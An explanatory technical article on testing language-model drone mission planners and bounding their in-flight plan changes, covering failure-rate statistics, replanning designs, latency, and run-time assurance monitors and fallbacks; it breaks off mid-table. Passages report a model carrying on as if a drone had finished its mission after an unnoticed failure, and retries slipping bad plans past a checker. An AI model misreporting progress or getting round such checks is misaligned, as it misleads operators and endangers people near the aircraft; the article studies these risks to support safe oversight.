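A plan written at the launch site can use information that wasn't available when the operator froze the mission. Suppose that on Wednesday the wind is 8 m/s and the only charged battery is the old 600 s one, which can't power the full roof survey in that wind. The operator could fly the frozen twelve-point version if it has passed in that wind. A language model given the wind and battery readings could instead write a fourteen-point plan that takes 380 s and uses as much charge as about 434 s of flying in still air, just within the 450 s that the battery can spare. The model could also route the drone around a crane that arrived that morning, whereas a frozen mission would have to wait.

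The operator can simulate the new plan before takeoff, or rely on earlier tests of the planner that wrote it.

### Simulating the new plan first

If the new plan passes in simulation, the operator can freeze it and treat it like any other frozen mission.

NASA did this for the Perseverance rover, which made the first drives on another world planned by artificial intelligence on 8 and 10 December 2025, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped plan the route. The Robot Report says engineers then ran the drive commands through a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending the commands to Mars. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers used the modelling to check the rover's projected positions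 and look for hazards along the route. The rover drove 210 m on the first day and 246 m on the second.

The simulator needs the same up-to-date information as the model. If the operator adds a crane to the prompt but not to the simulated site, a pass doesn't show whether the drone will avoid it. Updating the site and running the simulation also takes time, which the operator may not have before launch.

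### What a clean test of the planner shows

Without time to simulate the new plan, the operator needs a limit on how often the planner writes a bad one. Suppose the tester draws n requests at random from those expected in use, generates a plan for each, simulates all n flights, and every flight meets the requirements. If the planner's true failure rate is p, the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

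(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Simulated flights, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the true failure rate were above the limit, a test this long would finish without a failure less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be far below the limit, but the test can't show that. The limit covers only failures in simulation, so the tester has to add the probability that the real aircraft strays further than the margin allows.

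A single failure in 300 flights raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%. To get back to 1.0%, the tester needs about 470 flights in total, with no second failure. The tester can't correct the prompt and strike the failure from the record, because a corrected prompt makes a new planner, and its count starts at zero. The tester should also draw new requests for the new planner, because the old 300 are no longer a fair sample once someone has adjusted the prompt to pass them.

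### What to sample

Everything that can change the plan or the outcome of the flight belongs in the sample:

- the type of mission and the wording of the request
- the site, its map and its obstacles
- the battery, the payload and the launch position
- the wind and the sensor errors
- the replies of any tools, such as a map service
- the chance in the model's choice of words

Test conditions should appear about as often as they do in real use, and in realistic combinations. If operators mostly use old batteries on busy winter days, the tests should combine weak batteries with cold air. Logged requests from operators are better than requests the tester makes up, because testers tend to write clear ones.

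Generating 300 plans from one prompt tests only the last item on the list, along with whatever conditions vary in the simulator. Suppose the planner always fails on L-shaped roofs, and one request in ten is for an L-shaped roof. A tester who picks one request at random and repeats it 300 times has a 90% chance of picking another kind of roof and seeing no failures. A tester who picks thirty requests at random and generates one plan for each has only a 4% chance of missing the fault.

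Ten plans for each of 30 requests also makes 300 flights. If the plans for a given request tend to pass or fail together, as those for AeroEval's farm survey did, the safe choice is n = 30, which gives a limit of 9.5% instead of 1.0%. Repeating a request shows how much its plans vary, but adding new requests is a better way to lower the limit.

### When the requests at takeoff are different

The limit applies to the mix of requests that the tester sampled. *Total variation distance* measures how far the mix in real use is from that one. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two mixes give to any one set of cases. If P is the tested mix, Q the mix in use, and F the set of cases in which the flight fails, then

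Q(F) ≤ P(F) + TV(P, Q),

because F is one of the sets over which the distance takes the maximum. The failure rate can therefore rise by at most the total variation distance.

Suppose 5% of requests at takeoff are unlike anything tested, and the rest follow the tested mix. The distance between the tested mix and the actual one is then 5%, so a limit of 1% from testing rises to about 6%. The untested requests account for 5 points of that, so testing the familiar ones ten times as much would only lower it to about 5.1%. Keeping untested requests away from the planner is more effective. Software can check each request against the tested mission types and the tested ranges for battery, wind and site size, and offer a frozen mission for anything outside them.

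The inequality allows for the worst case in every change to the mix, so it can be far too pessimistic when only the proportions shift. Suppose 240 of the 300 tested requests were for flat roofs and 60 for pitched ones, all 300 flights passed, and the two types are equally common in use. The distance is 30%, and the limit rises to 31%, which is too high to be useful. The tester can instead calculate a separate 95% limit for each type, 1.2% from the 240 flights and 4.9% from the 60, and average them. The result is a limit of 3.1% with at least 90% confidence, because both 95% limits have to hold.

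Methods that let a robot ask for help also depend on the mix of scenarios tested. KnowNo, for example, uses held-out examples to work out which next steps are plausible, and asks a person if more than one remains. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) notes that KnowNo's guarantee holds for the mix of scenarios used in calibration, and only for the choice of step. The guarantee does not cover a gust that pushes the robot off course.

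### Several plans in one flight

If the planner writes a new plan five times during a flight, and each plan fails at most 1% of the time, the probability that at least one fails is at most 5%. This limit is the sum of the five probabilities, and it holds even if the failures are related. If they were independent, the probability would be at most 4.9%.

The 1% limit on the failure rate has to hold for plans written in the air, which start with a half-empty battery and from wherever the drone is. Testing only requests made from the launch pad doesn't establish that limit. It may be easier to simulate whole flights, including all their replanning. If 300 simulated flights finish without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.0% per flight, however many plans each flight contained, as long as real flights replan in the same way.

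### Regenerating until a plan passes

An operator with a quick automatic checker may want to regenerate the plan until the checker accepts one. This works well if the checker never accepts a bad plan. Otherwise, each new attempt is another chance for one to get through.

Suppose a request is hard, and only 10% of the model's plans for it are good. The checker accepts every good plan and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 plans, it accepts the 10 good ones and 9 of the 90 bad ones, so 47% of the accepted plans are bad. That share is the same however many attempts the operator allows, but the probability of ending up with a bad plan is not:

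| Attempts allowed | Good plan accepted | Bad plan accepted | No plan accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 4 | 30% | 27% | 43% |
| No limit | 53% | 47% | 0% |

In general, if a fraction g of the plans is good and the checker accepts a fraction a of the good plans and b of the bad ones, the share of bad plans among those accepted is

(1 − g)b / [(1 − g)b + ga].

In a small test, AeroEval's judge accepted a quarter of the bad flights. If b is a quarter, 69% of the accepted plans for this request would be bad.

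The original checker does much better on an easy request, where 90% of plans are good, and only about 1% of the plans it accepts are bad. The operator may not know whether a request is easy or hard, but the number of rejections helps distinguish them. Three rejections in a row happen with fewer than one in a thousand easy requests and with more than half of the hard ones. A plan that passes on the fourth attempt therefore deserves far less trust than one that passes on the first, even though both passed the same check.

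The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. When the checker explains each rejection, as AeroEval does, the model can correct real mistakes, and the share of good plans may rise from one attempt to the next. The model may also produce a plan with a fault that the checker can't detect. Only a test of the whole process, including retries, can show which effect is larger. The test needs a more reliable method than the checker for evaluating plans, such as full simulation with exact geometry, or it will miss the same bad plans.

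A sensible rule is to allow two or three attempts, then fly a frozen mission or cancel. The operator should also decide beforehand how many times to simulate each plan, and count every run. If gusts in the simulator vary at random and a marginal plan passes one run in ten, then ten runs will produce at least one pass 65% of the time.

### Remote Agent

Long before language models, spacecraft engineers had to test a planner without knowing what plans it would produce. In May 1999, NASA software called Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft Deep Space 1. Controllers on Earth sent it goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours. An onboard planner turned the goals into a schedule, and an executive program carried it out. After a serious fault, the planner wrote a new schedule from whatever state the spacecraft was in, and nobody could review that schedule before the executive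 began running it.

*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes how the team tested that planner. They listed 20 inputs, including the start time, the state of the camera, the duration of turns and the random seed that the planner used to choose between options. Many inputs had an enormous range, so the team used their judgement to pick a few values of each. One group of tests changed a single input from a case known to work, which made the cause of a failure easy to find. Another combined the inputs so that every pair of values occurred together at least once. A program checked each plan against requirements that spacecraft engineers had reviewed in plain English, but running all 289 cases and analysing the results still took about six weeks of work.

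These two groups of tests found 88% of the known defects that led to a wrong plan or no plan, but only half of those in the planning engine and the interfaces. The zero-failure formula would give a limit of 1.0% for 289 passes, but it doesn't apply because the team chose the cases to expose faults instead of drawing them at random from expected use. Smith and colleagues acknowledge they had no objective measure of the planner's reliability.

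In March 1999, two months before the flight, the main scenario shrank from six days to two. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that the shorter schedule had no slack between activities, so the planner had to search harder and sometimes ran out of time. The tests had also assumed that a spacecraft turn takes at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour.

There was no time to repeat everything, so the team concentrated on when a new plan might have to start. Two days contain 172,800 seconds, and a fault could occur in any of them. The engineers used the planner's rules to identify 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and tested 88 start times at, near and between them. They found two more bugs and worked out that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of start times, for which they prepared a contingency procedure.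 Eighty-eight clean tests at random times would only have put an upper limit of 3.3% on the failure rate. The engineers could learn more from the same number of tests because they knew the planner's rules. A tester can't work out such boundaries for a language model, which is one reason to rely more heavily on large random samples.

The flight began on 17 May. The planner took a different search path to its first plan than it had in a rehearsal the day before, though the plan was still correct. The team had believed the conditions were the same, but the file of asteroids to photograph turned out to be different.

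The next morning, Remote Agent failed to switch off the ion engine. Two processes in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, a *deadlock*. The deadlock required a rare coincidence of timing that had not occurred in thousands of opportunities on the ground. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports over 300 hours of system testing without a deadlock. Even 3,000 trials without a deadlock would be compatible with a failure rate of one in a thousand, and timing on the spacecraft may have differed from timing on the ground.

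Two years earlier, Havelund and colleagues had used the model checker SPIN to exhaustively search a simplified model of part of the executive, and had found an error of the same form in another part of the code. Exhaustive search suits this kind of fault because it covers every possible order of events, including those too rare to show up in a test.

Engineers quickly wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it hadn't been tested enough. The team prepared a new six-hour scenario overnight and flew it on the Friday with the old software, completing the remaining objectives. The planner itself had shown no faults in flight. A test of a drone planner should also include the program that executes the plans, since a good plan is of little use if that program stops halfway through it.

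### Perseverance's onboard planner

Perseverance also has an onboard planner, separate from the language model that helped with the two drives. It has less freedom than Remote Agent, because people on Earth choose the activities and it decides when to do them. Before the planner took over on 5 October 2023, the rover carried out activities at times fixed in advance, as Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) explain in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*. The ground team allowed extra time for each activity, and the rover sat idle if one finished early. The planner can start the next activity sooner or let the rover sleep to save energy.

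The rover's planner reschedules when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or takes more or less time than expected, and at regular intervals. It does this about 16 times per Martian day on average (Reich and Chien, 2025, *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*), so the ground team can't know the final schedule when it sends the activities.

The engineers built most of their tests around what the planner had to do, such as heat a motor before use, share out energy, or respond to a fault. They also took plans that the rover had carried out over about 500 Martian days and converted them for the new planner. The whole campaign came to 182 test cases. Because they had so many real plans and measurements, they dropped a formal campaign of randomly varied simulations, although Reich and Chien say it would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing. A drone operator with a new planner and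 few logged flights still needs those random tests.

The planner is fairly simple, partly because the rover's computer is slow. Once it has placed an activity in a schedule, it doesn't go back and try another position, which saves computing time. The engineers also replaced a numerical search with a table lookup, which always takes the same time and is certain to finish, and they proved that every scheduling run ends. They left out a feature that would have adapted the planner's timing to its own speed, because the gain didn't justify the extra complexity and testing.

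The planner then took over gradually. It ran on a full-scale rover on Earth in 2022 and had three short trials on Mars in mid-2023 before the switch in October. Testing had revealed 59 problems, and by early 2025 another six anomalies had appeared in flight. None was serious enough to make the team return to fixed times. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had handled 384 plans over 656 Martian days and run 10,688 scheduling cycles. Each plan accounts for about 28 of those cycles on average, so they don't count as 10,688 independent tests.

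The extra flexibility now lets the ground team add optional activities that run only if there is enough time and energy. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, Chien found that 96% of these optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the planned activities. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports an overall gain in scientific productivity of more than 10%.

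A drone operator can introduce regeneration in the same gradual way. Each time a frozen mission flies, the language model can also write a plan for that day's request and conditions, which the operator later simulates but doesn't fly. After 50 different jobs with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 5.8%, which might be acceptable over an empty field. Reaching 1.0% takes 300 jobs, or a larger set of simulated requests modelled on the real ones.

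## How language models change a plan in flight

Partway through a roof survey, an operator might ask for a closer look at a dark patch near the skylight. The system's design determines how much of the plan this request can change. In some systems, the language model writes the whole plan before takeoff, and the software calls the model again only if something fails. In others, the plan includes replanning steps, or the model chooses one action at a time. When the model makes more of the decisions during the flight, the operator can simulate less of it beforehand.

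### A full plan, and a new one only after a failure

PEACE, the system that Uysal and colleagues built, leaves little of the plan open:

1. Detection software finds objects in the camera image, and a depth camera supplies their positions. A flag marks positions with unreliable depth readings.
2. When the operator types a request, the software adds a snapshot of these objects and of the drone's state to the prompt.
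3. The model replies once, with its reasoning and an ordered list of *typed* tool calls. "Typed" means that each tool accepts only certain kinds of values, such as a number of metres.
4. A separate program checks every movement command. If an altitude is outside the permitted band, the program changes it to the nearest permitted value. It rejects any command that would cross the geofence.
5. Another program sends the calls to the autopilot in order, without consulting the model.
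6. If a call fails, the software takes a fresh snapshot and asks the model for a new plan. It allows only a limited amount of replanning.

As long as every call succeeds, the drone follows the plan that existed at takeoff, which the operator could have simulated. The altitude correction in step 4 is an exception. If the plan sets an altitude of 30 m and the limit is 25 m, the drone flies at 25 m without replanning. The simulation covers this correction only if it includes the same checking program with the same limits.

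The fresh snapshot matters because a plan written for takeoff can be wrong in mid-flight. By the end of its seventh hover, the roof survey has used about 182 s of the 540 s the battery allows, so a new plan may take at most 358 s. A model that still had the takeoff prompt might plan for the full 540 s. The drone state that Uysal and colleagues describe contains position, motion, flight mode and whether the motors are armed, so an operator with a battery requirement would have to add the remaining charge.

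If a system replans only after a failed call, a moving target or a new obstacle also has no effect on the plan until it makes a call fail. Some failures produce no error. In one of the simulated flights that Crase and colleagues ran with a different system, the drone kept climbing while the model continued as if the drone had flown north and finished the mission.

Uysal and colleagues tested PEACE on 108 prompts, ranging from simple takeoffs to missions with several steps and requests that break the safety rules. They ran the tests only in simulation and gave no success rate. Prompts with explicit numbers produced the most reliable plans, and in longer missions an undetected failure in one step could ruin the rest. The tests show that the design can work, but they don't tell an operator how often it replans or how good the new plans are.

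### Plans that contain replanning steps

The 2023 system *TypeFly* has its own small programming language, which includes the instruction `replan`. It stops the current plan and asks the model for a new one, based on the latest scene and the previous plan. There are three ways to trigger it:

- The model can write `replan` into the plan.
- The user can set a rule, such as replanning after a turn of more than 180° or a forward move of more than 10 m.
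- The software triggers it after a syntax error or a mechanical fault.

For the task "Turn around and go to the apple", the model can write `turn_cw(180);replan`. If the drone finds an obstacle after turning, the next plan might be `move_left(50);goto('apple')`. This task was tested on a small real drone in an office, with a chair in front of the apple. It succeeded in seven of ten flights with replanning and in none of ten without it. In the three failed flights with replanning, the system had misjudged the size of the chair.

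When the model writes `replan` into the plan, the operator can see before takeoff where the model will write a new one. They can simulate the flight up to that point and then test a sample of the plans the model writes there. Rules can trigger replanning much more often. All 17 legs of the roof survey are longer than 10 m, so the distance rule could trigger 17 replans. If each new plan fails at most 1% of the time, the whole flight could fail up to 17% of the time.

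TypeFly also starts flying before the model has finished writing the plan, carrying out each statement as soon as it is complete. This shortened the wait for the first action by up to 62% compared with plans in Python. But no complete plan exists when the drone starts to move, so nobody can simulate the whole plan first.

Chen, Schott and Zhong (2026), two of whom helped develop TypeFly, tested its successor, *TypeGo*, on a four-legged robot. They argue that writing a full plan delays the first action and leaves the robot unable to recover when the scene changes, while planning step by step makes it pause between actions. TypeGo runs several planners at once. One divides the task into parts and reconsiders them every two seconds, and another writes the next few actions while the robot is still carrying out the current one. In early tests, this halved the delay per step compared with step-by-step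 planning and cut the time to the first action by 73% compared with writing a full plan. A drone that reconsidered its plan every two seconds could change it about 210 times during the roof survey.

TypeGo also has *reflexes*, such as stepping back half a metre when anything comes within 20 cm. A language model translates the user's description of a reflex into code in advance, and the robot runs that code without the model. A tester can therefore simulate a reflex like any other fixed program.

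### One action at a time

In the most open-ended designs, the model chooses one action at a time. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that could choose from four actions: fly towards a point in the camera image, turn, hold position to think, or declare arrival. The drone flew at most 3 m per flying step, and the model then received a new image and a list of its last five actions. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, completed 64% of the simulated single-drone tasks. Because this design has no full plan that could be fixed before the flight, the operator needs a claim about the planner rather than about a particular plan.

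A more restricted version gives the model a small library of manoeuvres that engineers have verified. At each step, the model receives the drone's state, the positions of tracked objects and the mission, and picks one manoeuvre and its parameters. A conventional controller then calculates the path and steers around any obstacles the model has reported. This controller is essential, since in a simulated test without it, the drone touched an obstacle that the model had reported correctly.

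Verifying each manoeuvre does not verify the whole flight, because the model still chooses the order and number of manoeuvres. Eight manoeuvres can form more than a billion ten-step sequences. A single 60 m leg may be safe, but a flight with too many such legs will run down the battery.

Language models are also poor at timing. Ramos Silva and Burke point out that a model has no clock and can let time pass only by making another tool call. When they asked models to hover for about ten seconds, the hovers lasted between 1.1 and 26.7 s, and only 26 of 110 were within two seconds of the target. If all sixteen hovers in the roof survey took 26.7 s, the flight would be 267 s longer, but it has only 120 s to spare. Another 20 trials failed. In these, the server reported success as soon as it accepted a movement command, and the model sent the next command without checking that the drone had arrived.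 Code outside the model should therefore time the hovers and confirm each arrival.

### Why the plan changes, and what happens to the evidence

A plan can change in flight because of a new instruction, a new observation, a failed action or a delay. Each has a different effect on whether the earlier simulation still applies.

| Cause | Roof survey example | What the earlier simulation still covers |
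|---|---|---|
| **New instruction** | The operator asks for a closer look at the skylight | The old plan, if the drone keeps to it, but not the detour |
| **New observation** | The camera shows a crane beside the roof | Neither the old plan nor a new one near the crane, if the simulated site had no crane |
| **Failed action** | The drone does not reach the eighth point | The flight up to the failure, and any response to that failure that the operator also simulated |
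| **Delay** | A headwind makes the drone 50 s late | The path past fixed obstacles, but the battery margin has shrunk |

When a new instruction would change the plan, the operator can refuse the change and keep relying on the old evidence. Refusing doesn't work when the drone has observed a new crane, because the old plan may now lead straight into it. If the simulations of an open plan already included cranes in various positions, the new observation may fall within the tested range, in which case the evidence still applies.

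After an action fails, someone has to find out how far the drone got and why it stopped. A blocked path may affect only the next leg, but a weak motor changes the vehicle, so the earlier simulations no longer apply to any plan, including the flight home.

A delay may not require a new plan. The roof survey has 120 s to spare, so a delay of 50 s leaves 70 s if the rest of the flight goes as planned. But if the headwind is also draining the battery faster, the operator has to go by the measured charge instead of the clock.

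Sometimes the drone can return to the old plan after a detour. TypeGo's scheduler permanently replaces the old task when the user gives a new one, but when reacting to a passing event, it pauses the task and resumes it later. After the closer look at the skylight, the drone could return to the seventh point and continue the survey. The old simulation still covers the remaining path, but the detour has used 40 s of the spare time.

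An interruption can also cause a failure later in the flight. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) tested trained drone controllers that used no language model, with a supervisor sometimes taking over to avoid collisions. In one set of tests, the rate of successes lost to these interruptions was about 0.47 with a standard controller and 0.24 to 0.38 with controllers designed to cope with them. A tester should therefore simulate the whole flight, including the return to the old plan.

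### How far the drone flies during a model call

The slowest model that Ramos Silva and Burke tested took a median of 3.1 s to reply each turn. At 5 m/s, a drone covers 15.5 m in that time, about a quarter of a leg of the roof survey. If the drone keeps flying while the model replies, the new plan starts from a place the drone has already left. A drone that flew on past the end of a row would cross the fence 30 m away after six seconds.

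The median reply time understates the delay for half of the replies, and more reasoning can add a great deal to it. When Park and colleagues used GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5 to direct several drones, calls with medium reasoning effort took 14 to 21 s, long enough for a drone to fly 70 to 105 m at 5 m/s. A reasoning setting that produces better plans before takeoff may therefore be too slow to use during flight.

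The drone can hover while it waits for the model, but this uses up the battery. A model that commands the roof survey one action at a time has to choose at least 33 actions (17 legs and 16 hovers). At 3.1 s per action, the waiting adds 102 s and leaves only 18 s to spare. Replanning once after a failure adds about 3 s. According to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a review of the field, developers rarely specify whether a robot holds its position, continues its last command or retreats while it waits for the model. The simulation has to reproduce what the real drone will do during that wait.

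Many simulators pause while the model reasons, so the 15.5 m becomes zero. In *FireGround* (2026), a test of decisions in simulated house fires, one model scored 27.38 percentage points higher when the simulator paused than when the fire kept developing. The pause may not explain the whole difference, because the model also responded faster in the paused runs, in 16 s on average instead of 21 s. In a log from *RT-Safe* (2026), a simulated agent collided with a pedestrian while the model was still deciding what to do, which could not have happened if the simulator had paused.

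A simulator that keeps running while the model computes can still leave out some of the delay. Park and colleagues also flew a real DJI Tello, whose video and command links slow down every step. Gemini 3.7 Flash took 3.5 s per step in simulation. It succeeded in 55% of simulated flights towards a moving target that was visible from the start, but in none of five real ones. A much smaller model that they had trained for the task took 0.6 s per step and succeeded in 27.5% of the simulated flights and three of the five real ones. Five flights per model are too few to give a reliable success rate. The target moved at only 0.15 m/s, so the delay could matter even more with a faster one.

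*Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, 2025) corrects for the pause by measuring how long the model takes to reply and then advancing the simulation by the same amount. At 30 frames per second, a 3.1 s reply advances it by 93 frames. Zheng's agent stands still during this time, but a drone that would keep flying in reality must also keep moving in the simulator.

Running the simulator at normal speed with real model calls is often simplest. A tester who speeds it up tenfold to get through 300 flights overstates the delay, because a 3.1 s reply then takes 31 s of simulated time, during which the drone flies 155 m. The simulation record should also include response times, because a busy server can delay a plan by three seconds and change the flight, even when the model returns an identical plan.

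### What it costs to forbid changes

An operator could avoid all these problems by forbidding changes in flight, but some missions would then fail. Without replanning, TypeFly never reached the apple behind the chair. In Ramos Silva and Burke's routine missions, the server refused at least one command in 27 trials, and the model still completed the mission in 22 of them. Ramos Silva and Burke did not test a change of plan in flight, so these results don't show how well a model would handle the request about the skylight.

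Delays can also make a fixed plan unsafe. In *Towards Reliable Aerial–Ground Vehicle Collaboration*, Mondal, Russo and colleagues (2026) studied a drone that recharges on a moving ground vehicle. The drone could fly for 100 s, but the plan allowed only 90 s between charges. In simulation, they added gusts and position errors and made the drone fly 15% slower than planned. Among flights planned to take more than 80 s, 83.33% exceeded 90 s without replanning, compared with 20.00% when the drone's route was replanned.

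This replanner followed fixed rules and used no language model. GPT-4o looked for hazards in photographs, but only in a separate demonstration. Whenever an action finished late, the replanner checked whether the drone could complete its remaining visits and still meet the vehicle within 90 s. If not, it removed visits from the end of the plan until the drone could reach a meeting point in time. If that failed, it raised the limit to 95 s and tried again, and as a last resort it landed the drone. The higher limit may explain some of the remaining violations.

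The percentages may come from very few flights. Mondal and colleagues used three simulated scenarios and did not give the number of flights, but five out of six is 83.33% and one out of five is 20.00%. The test also made violations likely. Without replanning, the tight flights took 14.3% longer than planned on average, enough to turn 80 s into 91 s. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a fixed plan would overrun on an ordinary day. The operator could have prevented most of these overruns by planning flights of at most 78 s, but the drone would then have made fewer visits per flight.

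The operator can also have a fixed rule, instead of a language model, choose between the full roof survey and the three-row version during the flight. The rule could start the fourth row only if the drone may still use at least 160 s of battery time, and otherwise send it home. The fourth row and the return take 128 s in still air, which leaves 32 s for further delays. The rule allows only two routes, and the operator can simulate both on Tuesday with different delays.

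## Limits on what an in-flight change may do

*Change limits* are rules that the operator sets before the flight and that software outside the language model enforces whenever the plan changes in the air. Strict limits might allow the drone only to return or land, while loose ones might allow any change that keeps it inside the geofence and within its battery capacity. Looser limits make more tasks possible, but less of the simulation evidence still applies after a change.

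### Four kinds of limit, from strict to loose

| What the model may change | Simulation evidence that still applies | What the roof survey can't do |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing, except to return or land** | The tested plan up to the moment it stops, and the tested return or landing | Take a closer look at the skylight, or fly round a new crane |
| **Which tested mission to fly** | The evidence for the chosen mission, if the operator also tested the switch to it | Anything nobody prepared, such as a closer look at an unexpected spot |
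| **Named values within tested ranges** | Simulations that cover the ranges, including combinations of values | Add points, change their order or take a new route |
| **Any plan inside fixed limits on space, speed, altitude and energy** | Evidence about the limits and the software that enforces them, but none that the new plan does the job | Leave the fence, or stay out longer than the battery allows |

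Even the strictest option needs some simulations of its own. A return from the far corner of the grid crosses the roof diagonally, which the survey never does, and flies at whatever height the autopilot's return setting specifies. The operator can simulate a return from each of the 16 points and from the middle of each of the 17 legs, 33 flights in all. Landing on the spot needs a separate check of what is below, because the drone could come down on a skylight.

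If the model may choose among tested missions, the operator has to test the switch as well. Testing a mission from the pad with a full battery doesn't show that it will work from the seventh point with 182 s already used. The number of possible flights also grows quickly. Suppose the operator prepares an optional 40 s closer look at each of the sixteen points. The 120 s to spare allow at most three of them per flight, which still makes 697 different flights, counting the one with none. In OpenGo, a robot dog that Ramos Silva and Burke describe, the model likewise can only pick skills that people have written, reviewed and tested in simulation, so every new use needs a new skill.

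Ranges for named values avoid most of this preparation, but the operator has to test them together. Suppose the model may set the speed of the roof survey between 4 and 5 m/s and each hover between 10 and 15 s. If only the speed changes, to 4 m/s, the flight takes 475 s. If only the hovers change, to 15 s, it takes 500 s. Both are within the 540 s limit, but with both changes the flight takes 555 s and breaks the battery requirement. The tester should simulate every combination of extremes (eight flights for three values) and some points in between, since the worst case isn't always at an extreme. The operator can then narrow the ranges, or keep them and add a limit on the total time.

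The loosest option relies on a claim about the limits, because nobody can simulate all the plans that the model might write.

### Monitor, switch and fallback

*Run-time assurance* means bounding a component that cannot itself be verified with a simpler monitor and a safe fallback. The usual reference for aircraft is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known by its number, F3269. ASTM is an organisation that publishes technical standards. Its term for the unverified component is the *complex function*, which in this case is the language model. Four other parts surround it, and the designer has to develop all of them to the level of assurance that a safety assessment calls for:

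- An *input manager* checks the sensor data, for example by dropping impossible values and comparing sources.
- A *safety monitor* watches the aircraft, the commands of the complex function, or both.
- A *switch* passes on the commands of exactly one source at a time.
- A *recovery function* supplies safe commands when the monitor selects it, for example to brake and fly home.

The monitor uses two boundaries. The outer boundary, called the *predefined bounds*, is the limit that the aircraft must never cross, such as the fence. The inner boundary is the *trigger threshold*, where the monitor hands control to the recovery function. If the aircraft still crosses the outer boundary, the arrangement has failed. The gap between the two must therefore be wide enough to allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and ASTM requires the designer to determine these delays.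 If the threshold is too far inside the outer boundary, it causes false alarms, and the system may switch back and forth between the model and the fallback.

In ASTM's main example, the unverified component is a human pilot. A system on US Air Force F-16s predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It leaves the pilot in control until impact is imminent, then flies a recovery manoeuvre and gives control back once the aircraft is clear. The system doesn't need to assess how well the pilot is flying, and a drone's monitor likewise doesn't need to assess whether the model's plan is sensible.

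Members of the group that wrote this edition explain where such a system may operate. According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, two conditions must hold at every operating point: a monitor can detect the misbehaviour there, and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe there. In symbols, the permitted set is

D = D_M ∩ D_R,

where D_M contains the points that at least one monitor covers and D_R those that at least one recovery function covers. The designer has to close any gap with a new monitor or fallback, or forbid operation there.

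The roof survey has such a gap. Over most of the roof, the drone can fall back on returning to the pad or landing where it is. Over the skylight, only returning is safe, and that requires enough charge. If the model sent the drone there with a nearly empty battery, the drone would have no safe fallback. The operator can close the gap by requiring the drone to always keep enough charge to return, or by keeping it away from the skylight.

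A fallback can also be safe without saving the aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone project at the German Aerospace Center in which crossing the geofence ends the flight, so that the aircraft can't reach a populated area.

The monitor doesn't depend on how the complex function works, so the operator can keep the evidence about the limits when the provider replaces the language model.

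### Every accepted change has to leave a way home

Suppose the operator asks the drone to wait at the far corner of the grid until a crane has swung out of the camera's view. If the drone waits too long, it won't have enough charge to get home, so the check has to include the return flight. The far corner is 163 m from the pad, so the return takes 33 s, plus 20 s for the descent. To land with its reserve intact, the drone must leave the corner within 487 s of takeoff. If a headwind slows it to 3 m/s over the ground, it must leave by about 465 s, or earlier if the wind also makes it use more power.

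The check is simpler for a plan with a definite end. If the new plan ends on the pad within 540 s, the drone can also fly straight home from any point along it within that time, because the straight route is never longer than the rest of the plan. This holds in still air when nothing blocks the straight line.

A method called *gatekeeper* attaches a way home to every new path. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) sets out the steps:

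1. The planner proposes a path.
2. The software takes the first stretch of it and joins on a *backup trajectory*, which brings the vehicle to a known safe state within a fixed time.
3. It checks the combined path from the present moment until the vehicle reaches the safe state.
4. If the combined path passes, the vehicle commits to it.

Although the check covers a limited time, the guarantee holds indefinitely because a backup controller keeps the vehicle in the safe state once the vehicle reaches it. For a drone, the safe state could be sitting on the pad with the motors off.

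If a proposed change fails the check, the vehicle keeps the path it had already committed to. *Provably Safe Stein Variational Clarity-Aware Informative Planning* (2025) specifies this rule for a robot that gathers information. The committed path also ends in a backup, so rejecting a change never leaves the vehicle without one. The software needs a safe path to start from, and the frozen roof survey can serve as that path.

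The software can also accept part of a change. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes the algorithm as trying the longest stretch of the new path first and shortening it until the combined path passes. Suppose that after the seventh hover, when 358 s remain, the model proposes a route that needs 400 s. The drone could fly the proposed route until it has just enough time to get home, then turn back. An operator who would rather have the original survey than part of the new route should reject the whole proposal.

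If several drones share the roof, each new path must also avoid the others' backups. In *R3R* (2025), a drone that replans checks its new path against the paths its neighbours have committed to, and it can't rely on a neighbour to move out of the way later.

All these guarantees depend on the map and the vehicle model. If a crane moves across the return route after the check, the backup is no longer safe, and the software has to look for another one.

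### How far a waypoint may move

The fence of the roof survey runs 30 m outside the grid. The model can't use all of this space, because a drone that overshoots a waypoint needs room to stop. Suppose the drone normally stays within 3 m of its planned path, its position estimate can be off by 2 m, the monitor and the autopilot together take 1 s to react, and the drone brakes at 2 m/s². At a speed v, braking takes v²/(2 × 2) metres, so at 5 m/s the drone needs:

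| | Distance |
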